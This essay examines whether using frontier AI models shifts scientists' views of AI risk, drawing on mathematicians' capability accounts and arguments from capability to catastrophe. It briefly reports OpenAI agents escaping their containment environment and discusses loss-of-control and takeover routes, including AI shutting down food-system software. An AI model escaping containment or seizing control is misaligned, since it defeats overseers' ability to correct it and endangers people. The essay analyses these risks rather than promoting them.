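# Does using frontier AI models change how scientists outside machine learning judge AI risk?

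## What counts as hands-on exposure and what counts as a risk judgement

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, code or mathematics in reply to a prompt. Scientists in many fields began to use them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By August 2026 a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI, according to *AI in math*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks progress in the field. Many of these users are outside scientists, meaning working researchers whose field is neither machine learning nor AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm). Some of them say that working with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, changed how they think about AI. Whether it changed how dangerous they think AI is, and whether it should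 have, are separate questions.

In February 2026, the applied mathematician Tamara Kolda belonged to First Proof, a group of mathematicians who published ten research questions they had solved. They kept their solutions private so that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The group put the questions to Gemini Deep Research and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which solved two of the ten, including Kolda's. Kolda says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both answers to her question used a published technique that her own solution lacked, and neither cited it. She suspected a borrowed result only because the two answers were so similar, and she had to find the source herself.

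What should she now believe? She has good evidence for a fairly narrow claim, that these systems could solve a specialist problem when the literature already held the key technique. Eight failures out of ten say something about reliability too. But the test gives her no direct evidence on whether somebody will use AI to build a weapon, or whether AI systems will slip out of human control. What she does believe, on her own account, is that AI will change mathematical research forever, that mathematicians will use it without being replaced by it, and that journals face a flood of papers stitched together from unchecked AI output. She does not mention mass harm at all. (Kolda specialises in data science and AI, so she stands closer to machine learning than most mathematicians do.)

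### What each kind of use lets a scientist see

Hands-on exposure means that a scientist has personally used a model for research, rather than only read or heard about it. The term covers activities that have little in common.

Editing and literature search are the shallowest kinds of hands-on exposure. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that ChatGPT finds references and connections that Google Scholar cannot. A scientist who uses a model this way sees how fluently it writes and how much it can recall, and if she looks up the references, she sees which ones it invented. She does not see it attempt anything new. Much of the exposure that papers acknowledge seems to be shallow. Of the mathematics preprints Epoch AI counted in August 2026, 25% acknowledged AI but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Epoch AI's *AI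 adoption and use* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge a language model. Actual use is certainly higher than these acknowledgements suggest. Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, describes a study in which two researchers at Peking University examined more than a million papers and found that most articles with signs of AI-written text did not disclose it.

Coding gives faster feedback, because you can see right away whether a program runs. The mathematician Geordie Williamson told Quanta that an experiment that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier now takes 20 minutes, but also that most of the time it doesn't work. Someone who codes with a model every day sees many failures, and so may have a better sense of how often it fails than someone who has seen one brilliant proof.

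In an own-problem test, a scientist gives a model an unsolved problem from her own research and judges the answer herself. Kolda's case does not quite qualify, because she already had a solution. Ernest Ryu, who works on optimisation theory at UCLA, ran a test that did qualify in October 2025. He asked whether a method that Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983 always settles on the minimum of a function or can overshoot and oscillate for ever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but they contained correct and useful steps before the error. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the sound parts and fed them back to the model. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

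A test like Ryu's shows how a model behaves on a problem whose answer can't be looked up, which shallower uses can't show. It also has limits. The tester can judge only what she can check, which is why Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advises beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. Ryu was steering the model, so he observed their combined performance. And people report the tests that work. Terence Tao, also of UCLA, describes scattered successes among many unreported failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with no human help and $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 3% of them.

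In long autonomous runs, AI agents work for hours without the scientist's involvement. An agent is a model set up to act in many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI published the prompt behind one successful proof, and according to Scientific American it told the model to split the work among as many as 64 parallel agents and to spend at least eight hours on it. Such runs are the only ordinary research use that could show, on a small scale, behaviour that bears on human control. A user who reads the logs, rather than just the finished proof, can see whether the system keeps to its task and what it does with its tools when nobody is watching.

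Scientists get closest to AI systems when they do structured testing for an AI company. The company may ask them to write or grade a fixed set of tasks, or let them work with tools it has not released. For example, Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues proved a result in algebraic geometry with two people then at Google DeepMind, partly using a system called FullProof that is not available to the public. Scientists who work on fixed tasks see failures as well as successes, and those who use unreleased tools see what others will have later. A biologist who tests whether a model will help with dangerous laboratory work sees refusals and lapses that a colleague using it to polish a manuscript never sees. But the company usually decides what to test, and the scientists who do this work are not a random sample of their field.

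### Why the month and the model matter

"I tried it and was not impressed" is a statement about one model in one month.

In 2023 most researchers used chatbots as an aid for text and code. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) describes the end of that stage at Argonne, a US national laboratory. In January 2024 Argonne gave its staff a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the 66 employees who answered a survey that spring, about half in scientific divisions, most had experimented with language models, but few used them regularly in their work. They used them mainly for code and structured text that they could verify. OpenAI had by then been selling the stronger GPT-4 for about a year, so a scientist whose experience came from Argonne's own tool had not used a frontier model.

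By late 2025 the models could take part in research. Quanta dates the change to July of that year, when several systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich found that models had become good conversation partners, even though they mixed subtle, original ideas with errors that no trained person would make. Tao and three co-authors tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

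In 2026 statements about the limits of AI began to go out of date within weeks. In March Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a completely autonomous AI. In May OpenAI published a counterexample, generated by one of its models, to a geometric conjecture that had been open since 1946. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken him weeks. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes him as saying that most mathematicians do not realise this is possible. On 6 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports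 that the company had posed 4,000 problems, which makes the claimed success rate about 9%, and that only 127 of the solutions came with code that lets a computer check the logic. Outside scientists could read these proofs but could not use the model that wrote them. Progress outside mathematics has been less even. In November Epoch tested six models, including the top two on its general capability index, on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

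One measure of the change is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch, with answers that a program can grade. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that it then solved the last problem that no model had solved. The two scores come from slightly different sets. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Those changes cannot account for the rise, because a model that solved 5% of the old set plus all 12 corrected problems would have scored only about a third.

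OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see part of it, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the original set, the model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 it didn't. If answers had leaked, the model would have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

The version matters as well as the month. The "Pro" setting uses much more computation on each question than the ordinary chatbot, so two colleagues who both "used ChatGPT" in the same week may have been using systems of quite different ability.

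### Capability, and four different risks

A capability judgement is a belief about what models can do now or will be able to do by some date. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto made one when he told Quanta that within 20 years AI tools will surely produce mathematics that is in many measurable ways better than any human mathematician's. Pak, by contrast, doubts that AI will make any progress on certain famous problems in number theory. Neither is a risk judgement, which is a belief about how likely a harm from AI is and how bad it would be. A scientist can revise a capability judgement without revising a risk judgement.

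"Risk" itself needs splitting, because scientists use the word for at least four things.

Research-quality risk is harm to the reliability of science. The Leiden Declaration, which a working group of 16 researchers drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, gives the standard examples: plausible proofs that are wrong, missing citations and reviewers under growing strain. Professional risk is harm to a discipline and its members through lost jobs, credit, training or shared understanding. The declaration covers this too, and The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* notes that it expresses particular concern about students and early-career mathematicians. Scientists can observe both kinds of harm at work, and many do.

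Misuse risk is harm that people do with AI on purpose, for example by making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or the permanent disempowerment of humanity by either route. Evidence about control mostly reaches scientists second-hand. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI had found further cases of its agents escaping the environment meant to contain them. A mathematician can check the ten proofs herself, but she has to rely on OpenAI and whoever investigates it for evidence about the escapes.

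The same terms can refer to different risks, which makes them easy to confuse. When Klowden and Tao write of "existential risks", they mean risks to the livelihoods of skilled people. In September 2026, twenty-five leading mathematicians warned of a "threat to intellectual work" and of "misalignment" between the outcome of using AI and its original purpose, in a letter that Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reproduces in part. In AI safety, "misalignment" usually refers to a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, but the letter is about mathematics losing sight of understanding. Peter Woit of Columbia University separates the two concerns in *Slopocalypse* (2026). He admits that he has trouble knowing what to think of the "AI alignment problem", but he has no doubt that OpenAI's conduct is hurting mathematics now. Counting him only as "concerned about AI" would lose that distinction.

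Surveys can blur kinds of risk in the same way. Wagman and colleagues asked Argonne's staff, "Please describe ethical concerns you have about using LLMs in your work". Across the survey and follow-up interviews, people raised invented facts, overreliance, data security, citation practice and jobs. Invented facts are a research-quality risk and lost jobs are a professional one, while leaks of sensitive data fit none of the four categories. Someone worried about engineered pandemics would have had little reason to say so, since the question was about her own work. The question suited the study's purpose, but a count of "concerned" staff would not measure concern about catastrophic risk. A broader question, such as "How concerned are you about AI?", combines every kind of worry into one score. If a year of use led a chemist to trust the model's references more but also to fear the information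 it can provide about toxins, her score might not change.

### A stance is not yet a revision

A stance is what somebody thinks at one time, while a revision is a change in that person's view between two known dates. Scientists' public statements are mostly stances, but readers tend to take them for revisions. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), for example, is based on a talk by a postdoctoral mathematician in Madrid who describes AI's rapid progress in mathematics and also volunteers for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of frontier models. This shows that the mathematician has a view about risk, but not that using the models produced it, since the view may well have come first.

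Recollection is slightly better evidence. In the University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a researcher recalls that AI at first filled in the details of proofs the team had already outlined, and in more recent papers supplied key ideas. This account compares before and after, but the researcher described both in retrospect, and people who have changed their minds remember their earlier views poorly.

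In *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, describes how useful he finds the models for his research as of August 2026, and points readers to a similar document from August 2025. Because he writes about usefulness and declines to make predictions, the two documents show a change in how he judges the models' capability, but not how he judges their danger.

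Evidence that a scientist revised a risk judgement must include at least a dated statement from before the exposure that names the harm and says how likely it seemed, and a later statement about the same harm in comparable terms. It must also record which model the scientist used between the two statements, when, and for what work. It should include the scientist's own reason for the change, because other events in that period could also explain it. A physicist who grew more worried between June and October 2026 may have spent those months working with a frontier model, but she will also have read the news about escaped agents.

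## How using the models changes judgements of capability

A change of mind about what the models can do usually follows a particular model's answer to a particular problem, so it is easier to document than a change of mind about danger. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, gives an unusually full account of such a change in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026).

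### Gowers's test of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

By spring 2026, Gowers had heard from colleagues that language models were good at spotting easy arguments that mathematicians had missed. He also knew that the models' cleverer arguments often turned out to have precedents. Around the end of April, he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on open questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. Papers like this introduce a new quantity and raise more questions about it than their authors have time to think through. Some of those questions are probably not very hard, so they suit students who are starting research.

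The questions are about the sums you get by adding every pair of numbers in a set of whole numbers, including each number with itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums and {0, 1, 3} gives six. A set of k numbers gives at least 2k − 1 sums and at most k(k + 1)/2, and every size in between can occur. Nathanson wanted to know how large the numbers must get to reach all of those sizes. He had proved that they never need to exceed 2^k − 1, which is about a billion for 30 numbers, and he asked whether that limit could be lowered.

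ChatGPT took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to find a construction in which the limit grows like k² instead. No construction can improve on that by more than a constant factor, because k(k + 1)/2 different sums require at least that many whole numbers. Nathanson's argument needs a set in which no two pairs have the same sum, and it in effect uses the powers of 2, which grow exponentially. Sets with this property are called Sidon sets, and mathematicians have long known of some whose members grow only quadratically. ChatGPT used one of those in place of the powers of 2. Gowers checked the argument himself. He thinks the replacement looks obvious once someone has rewritten Nathanson's proof in the right way, but he can't tell whether ChatGPT found it by doing that.

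Gowers next asked ChatGPT about adding h numbers at a time instead of two. He expected much less from it here, because he could not see how to start without a complete list of the possible sizes. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had found sets for every possible size once k is large enough, but the numbers in them grew exponentially with k. Gowers asked ChatGPT to tighten Rajagopal's argument. After about 17 minutes it proposed a bound that was exponential in only a little more than the square root of k, and it took about another 48 minutes to write this up. Gowers would have had to study Rajagopal's paper to check the result, so he sent it to Nathanson, who passed it to Rajagopal. Rajagopal thought it looked correct.

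Gowers then asked for a stronger result, a polynomial bound. ChatGPT produced a plan in 13 minutes and 33 seconds, checked the doubtful steps in 9 minutes and 12 seconds, and wrote a second preprint in 31 minutes and 40 seconds. All five steps, including the two earlier ones, took just under two hours. Rajagopal judged the result almost certainly correct.

Rajagopal also wrote a guest section on what was new in it. He thought the first improvement was a routine modification of his own work. The second rested on an idea he called original and clever, and he said he would have been proud to have it after a week or two of thinking. His sets contained chains such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64. Here 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 equals 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, and 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 equals 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, so each link makes two different selections of four numbers give the same sum. He needed those coincidences to control how many sums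 a set has, but the numbers in such a chain soon become enormous. ChatGPT broke the chain into separate pairs. It started with numbers whose short sums never coincide, which can stay fairly small, and also included four times each of them in the set. Each pair still produces a coincidence, and no number is multiplied by four more than once. The rest of the proof closely follows Rajagopal's.

Gowers rated the result as a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD, and says he made a "fairly large revision" upwards in his view of the models' mathematical ability. As he stresses, he contributed no mathematics himself, but the model did get some help. Rajagopal says he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether smaller sets could replace his chains. He had no idea whether such sets existed, but his question directed the model to the part of his construction that needed replacing.

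Gowers also qualifies his conclusion. Work in combinatorics tends to start from a definite question and reason back from it. In other areas, mathematicians often start from a set of related ideas and see where it leads, which requires a sense of which observations are interesting. He does not know how good the models would be at that. In his longer collaborations with them, they had made useful contributions but had not produced game-changing ideas. He expected all these remarks to go out of date within months. The episode left him with a professional worry, that supervisors can no longer start a PhD student on a relatively easy open problem if a model can solve it in an afternoon.

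### Pixton's two reports

Gowers changed his view over a single set of problems. Aaron Pixton's reports from August 2025 and August 2026 cover a year of ordinary research. They are a rare record of one person's view at two dates, each written down at the time.

| Task | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, diagrams, typesetting | Helpful, saves a lot of time | Helpful, and takes requests in plain language |
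| Finding relevant papers | Helpful as a starting point | Helpful as a starting point, far from infallible |
| Explaining or summarising papers | Unhelpful, too many mistakes | Poor, and summaries are dangerous to rely on |
| Talking through mathematics | Unhelpful, confused after a question or two | Good for checking whether he has missed something simple |
| Proving things | Unhelpful, standard methods and errors anywhere | Not yet particularly useful, though an attempt may contain a good observation |

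The biggest change is in how the models handle conversation. In 2025 Pixton found that they answered a first question well but, after a follow-up or two, mixed up definitions and made false claims with great confidence. He wrote that it would be very surprising if they could find errors in papers, given how many they made themselves. A year later he was asking them about statements of his own that he did not fully understand, and he rated them good at noticing a flaw in the setup, a counterexample or a standard proof. For instance, he asked about a fact on cutting polytopes into simpler pieces, which he believed but could no longer remember how to prove.

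Pixton's opinion of the models' proofs changed less. In the 2026 report, he describes asking a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested. The first of the answer's four steps contained a small observation he had not made, but the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, gave up and found a better argument himself. He says he would have been better off taking the observation and ignoring the rest.

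Pixton estimates that the models speed up his research by no more than about 15% overall, even though FrontierMath Tier 4 scores jumped over roughly the same year. The 15% measures usefulness to one mathematician, and a model could become far more capable without changing it much. His own understanding limits his progress, and that depends mostly on how long he has spent thinking. He never spent much time on code and literature search, so doing them faster saves him little. Many of his problems are also open-ended, such as finding a good formula for something, and he finds the models weaker on these than on statements to prove or disprove. He knows about the models' famous successes, and has favourites among them, but thinks they obscure how rarely the models succeed on problems that look hard.

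The 2025 report mentions GPT-5-Thinking, but the later one doesn't specify a version, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from Pixton learning what to ask them.

### Aaronson, Knuth, Tao and Litt

Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing theory at the University of Texas at Austin, says that a paper he posted in September 2025 was his first in which a key technical step came from AI. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025) he explains that he and Freek Witteveen had to show that the largest eigenvalue of a changing matrix (roughly, the most that the matrix stretches anything) could not start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1. GPT-5-Thinking took five minutes to give a first answer that was confident, plausible and wrong. Aaronson told it how he knew the answer was wrong, and after a few more rounds, within half an hour, it suggested adding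 up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. That sum becomes huge when any eigenvalue comes near 1, and it is simple enough to control. A year earlier he had tried similar problems on the first reasoning models, with much worse results. He concluded that a model could get an expert unstuck, though it could not write a whole paper.

Eleven months later, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson wrote that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science as people had known it. This second change in his view seems to have come more from other people's results than from his own trials. The post reports that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems, and that people who had found a better bound on a question he had raised in 2016 credited the main ideas to ChatGPT.

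Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist, began with a low opinion of generative AI. cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* reports that in April 2023 he gave ChatGPT 20 questions, saw it invent the chapter structure of a novel, and concluded that it was learning how to fake the task. On 28 February 2026, *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks. The problem is to take a network of m³ points, with three arrows leaving each point, and divide the arrows into three loops that each visit every point once. Claude found a rule for odd m on its 31st attempt, about an hour into the session. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

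The problem was Knuth's own, but his friend Filip Stappers ran the test. Stappers had to restart the session after errors and keep reminding Claude to record its progress. He then checked the rule by computer for odd m up to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof.

AI Beat's *the 2026 prediction* (2026) quotes Terence Tao's 2023 forecast that by 2026 AI, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. In September 2024 he said that working with an OpenAI reasoning model was like advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. In the longer remark, which the forum user jsomae reposted, Tao compared earlier models to an actually incompetent student and guessed that a competent one might be only one or two iterations away. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao*, he considered the models ready for prime time in mathematics and theoretical physics.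 OpenAI has an interest in that verdict, but Tao told Quanta Magazine much the same, that 2025 was when AI became useful for many different tasks. MBI Deep Dives' *From an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance* reports that he spoke of a move from scarce proofs to abundant ones at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026.

Tao's praise for the models rose steadily, but the later models may have confirmed his view of where AI was going rather than changed it, because he had forecast in 2023 roughly what he found in 2026. Knuth, who had published no such forecast, was shocked.

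A cautious judgement of the models can go out of date within months, as Daniel Litt's did. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI's podcast that the models were at about the level of a contest problem, though one could probably get more out of them with some work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* calls this obsolete by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. But Litt had been cautious only about the models available in January, and the 20-year forecast he gave Quanta, published in April, was bold.

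### Theoretical physicists

Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist who now writes about science, described what would impress him. 4 gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* lists several calculations in his old field that had not yet been done, including a particle-scattering calculation to nine loops. The number of loops is a rough measure of precision, and each extra loop typically multiplies the work. He reasoned that if AI could do such a calculation with the computers an academic has, it would have got round a limit that everyone took seriously.

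Staff at Anthropic read the post and solved the nine-loop problem for about $1,000 with Claude Science, using no internal model. Von Hippel did not conclude that the limit had fallen. He had thought the calculation would need either a great deal of computing power or a new technique, and it needed neither. It followed a clear recipe from earlier papers, and another group had got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. So he mostly revised his estimate of how hard the problem was. He did add that AI could probably not have done it six months earlier, and that people who had followed the field less closely would be more surprised than he was. (He had not seen the model's logs, and Anthropic paid him to write about the result, though he says it did not change his conclusions.)

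His view on quantum gravity did not change. In *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (4 gravitons, February 2026), he saw no reason to expect AI to come in and solve it. After the nine-loop result, he still thought that the obstacle was a choice between unpalatable assumptions, and that technical skill would not settle that choice.

The physicist Alessandro Strumia reported a more positive experience in a comment on Aaronson's August post. He was using AI to explore ideas in fundamental physics outside his main expertise, and compared it to talking to top physicists. A year earlier, when models were weaker, Pixton had advised extreme caution when using AI outside one's expertise.

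In an October 2026 post (Planet Musings, 2026), another physicist, Matt Strassler, called the advances of the previous couple of months historic. He had used no AI in his own current work on black holes and was relying on published results and his colleagues' work. For example, he cites Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who used Claude to solve whole classes of integrals that matter in particle physics and then to find other sciences in which the same integrals appear. Strassler says this would have been impossible before mid-2026. He also notes that theory alone cannot show which of several possible universes is ours. A chemist or biologist with a promising answer from a model may likewise need weeks in the laboratory to find out whether it is right, whereas Aaronson could check his in minutes.

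### Why people believe a test on their own problem

Quanta Magazine describes mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone, then began to play with them and were surprised. Why would playing with a model persuade someone who hadn't been persuaded by published results?

A researcher's judgement of a model's capability seems to change largely because she knows how hard her own problem is. For example, Henry Yuen, a theorist of quantum information, spent a couple of years in graduate school on parallel repetition, the question of how fast two players' chance of winning falls when they must win many copies of a game at once. In 2016 he proved that in the quantum version the chance falls at least polynomially, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. When an OpenAI model proved that it does, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that this batch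 of results affected him in a way that earlier announcements had not. He had not run the model and did not yet understand the proof. He presumed it was correct, partly because OpenAI was said to have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Knuth had not run the model either, and for both men the important thing was that they had tried the problem themselves.

What a success shows about a model's capability also depends on how much help the model had. Aaronson corrected GPT-5-Thinking several times and concluded that it was a useful partner for somebody who already knew what he was doing. Gowers, who supplied no mathematics, drew the stronger conclusion that a model could produce a PhD chapter more or less by itself.

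Gowers could verify the two-number result and Aaronson could verify his function, so neither had to trust a company's account of what its model had done. This advantage is shrinking as the proofs get longer. Yuen found that OpenAI's write-up covered routine setup at length but did not explain why anyone would have thought of the central step. Strassler makes a similar complaint about the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October. A Lean proof can establish that such an argument is right, but it does not give a researcher the understanding she needs to judge how clever it is.

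When scientists test a model on their own problems, a single success is good evidence that the model can do that kind of work at all, provided the idea was new and the model had little help. Such tests are poor evidence of how often the model succeeds, because the scientists have tried only a handful of problems, may have chosen ones that suit the model, and are more likely to write about a success than a failure.

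First Proof, the test that Kolda's group set in February 2026, was better designed to measure a success rate. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the project was a response to AI companies' fixation on advanced mathematics as a benchmark. Mathematicians rather than companies chose the ten questions and published them as a set, so that failures counted too. The organisers' own trial produced two correct answers. Panidapu writes in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that language models had solved six to eight of the questions by the time of writing, but notes that nobody had officially graded the answers. The count therefore depends heavily on who runs the models and who marks the work.

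The best model got six or seven of the organisers' second batch of ten problems basically right, according to the official results. Scientific American concluded that the models were emerging as useful but deeply flawed assistants. A mathematician who reads this learns more about the models' reliability than Gowers could from one paper's questions. She may still be less impressed than he was, because she has never struggled with any of the ten problems herself.

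### What lowers the estimate

The oldest complaint is that models make errors confidently. In August 2025 Pixton watched a model handle the case of an even number n and casually write "Since n/2 is odd", which is false when n is divisible by 4. The same month, Henkel (2025) found both real strengths and systematic flaws in the models then public, in *The Mathematician's Assistant*. Sam Hopkins, commenting on Aaronson's September post, said that his own long exchanges with chatbots usually ended in an argument with hidden bugs that took a long time to find. Newer models still make such errors. In 2026 Pixton lost days to three bad lemmas from a model because they were so believable.

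Some failures have disappeared very quickly, though. When Stappers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue with even values of m, it got stuck and eventually could not write and run its search programs properly. Knuth reported this on 28 February. By 6 March, a friend in Singapore had a program from GPT-5.3-Codex that worked for every even m he tried from 8 upwards, and the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro had written an apparently flawless 14-page proof that the program was correct. Yuen had a similar surprise. GPT 5.5 made little progress when he tried it on his parallel repetition problem, but OpenAI's proof appeared about a month later. Anyone who took either failure as a limit on AI would have been wrong within weeks.

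Performance across fields is still uneven. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, from August 2026, notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come on problems posed by Paul Erdős, and describes mathematicians trying to work out what makes those problems special. This fits Gowers and Pixton's doubts about more open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra failed at nearly all of even the Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Zvi records in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when OpenAI announced its ten solved problems that August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success.

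Scientists can also become less impressed when they learn that a model's apparently new idea was already in the literature. Gowers recalls that people could at first laugh off the models' solutions to Erdős problems, because many of the answers were already in print or followed easily from known results. Aaronson's readers soon pointed out that GPT-5-Thinking's function was related to a standard tool in random matrix theory, and one of them proposed a different function that seemed to simplify the whole argument. Aaronson accepted that he and Witteveen should have seen the idea, but he did not think this made the help less valuable, since filling in a step that an expert should have seen still speeds up research. Gowers adds that much of human mathematics also consists of combining known ideas.

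People have raised the same objection to the models' newest results. In August 2026, the result that most excited Aaronson was a lower bound on the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent, a function of a matrix closely related to the determinant. Two of his readers replied that the proof applied a method from the 1980s, and that mathematicians already knew stronger bounds for other formulas. One of them granted that adapting the method to the permanent was non-trivial work that would have been science fiction for an AI a year earlier, but said it was far from a breakthrough. Aaronson answered that if the old method was enough, it was strange that nobody had improved the bound for such a famous problem in decades.

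## What a judgement of capability implies about catastrophe

A mathematician who has worked through these doubts may still believe that a frontier model solved her problem. To conclude anything about catastrophe, she needs further claims, which philosophers have tried to list. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two claims, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a longer list in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

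For a scientist who starts from her own test of a model, the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has six steps: the ability she saw is real; it extends beyond her field; it will keep growing; people will give such systems the power to act, or the systems will take it; the systems, or the people using them, may have harmful aims; and the safeguards may fail. Some mathematicians take this conclusion seriously, including Olle Häggström and Jacob Tsimerman. Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with Andrew Critch.

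### From one solved problem to expert-level AI

The scientist's own use of the model bears most directly on whether its ability is real. In the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls "reasoning" and "understanding" misleading metaphors for computer processing that is very unlike human thought. Her warning is fair, but the argument about catastrophe depends on what a system can do. If the proof is correct and new, whether producing it counts as understanding doesn't affect that argument. A key idea taken from an old paper or from the scientist's own hints would affect it, and she is better placed than almost anyone to find out if that happened.

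A mathematician who uses a model learns much less about its ability in other fields than in her own, where a proof is entirely on paper and she can check it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a lethal virus to building with Lego without instructions. He said in a CNN story carried by Scripps News that the order, temperature and environment all have to be right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the result. Otherwise, he added, drug design would be very easy.

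The usual reply is that AI could be dangerous without being good at everything. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes Carlsmith's argument, in which AI systems only have to beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. That makes the inference from capability to catastrophe easier to defend, but a result in combinatorics is still weak evidence about most of the skills on his list. A mathematician who wants evidence about breadth could give the model a problem from a colleague's field and ask the colleague to mark the answer.

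One test can't show whether the ability will keep growing, but two tests of different models a year apart are more informative. Critics who expect a plateau argue that planning cannot come from making language models bigger, and that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that models have improved predictably with more computing power, that a great deal of money and talent is going into the work, and that AI systems may speed it up by improving other AI systems. They add that the critics' points may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years, the period their own argument covers. That last reply doesn't help a scientist who wants to know about the next twenty years. For her, the recent record is better evidence, including the steep rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores, though those scores, too, measure only mathematical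 ability.

A scientist may also extrapolate too readily from a success because it was her own. Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, told CNN how profound it feels when a computer finally does what its programmer intended. He thinks this feeling helps explain why people who see a drastic advance predict limitless ones.

People could also choose to stop growth. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that governments would agree to a lasting ban while each developer gains by continuing, but think a serious accident might change that. Using a model does not help a scientist judge whether such a ban is likely.

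### From expert-level AI to catastrophe

In a chat session, a model can only answer. A scientist who lets an agent run code for eight hours gives it some power to act, and learns how convenient that is. Noah Smith, an economics writer, grew more worried for roughly this reason. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he recalls arguing in 2023 that language models could not destroy humanity because they could only talk to people. He had overlooked that code is also a language, and that a model can check whether the code it writes works. He now worries that AI will write the software in tractors and food-processing machines, and could starve people by shutting that software down. He still thinks a robot takeover is some way off, because for years AI will need humans to act for it in the physical world.

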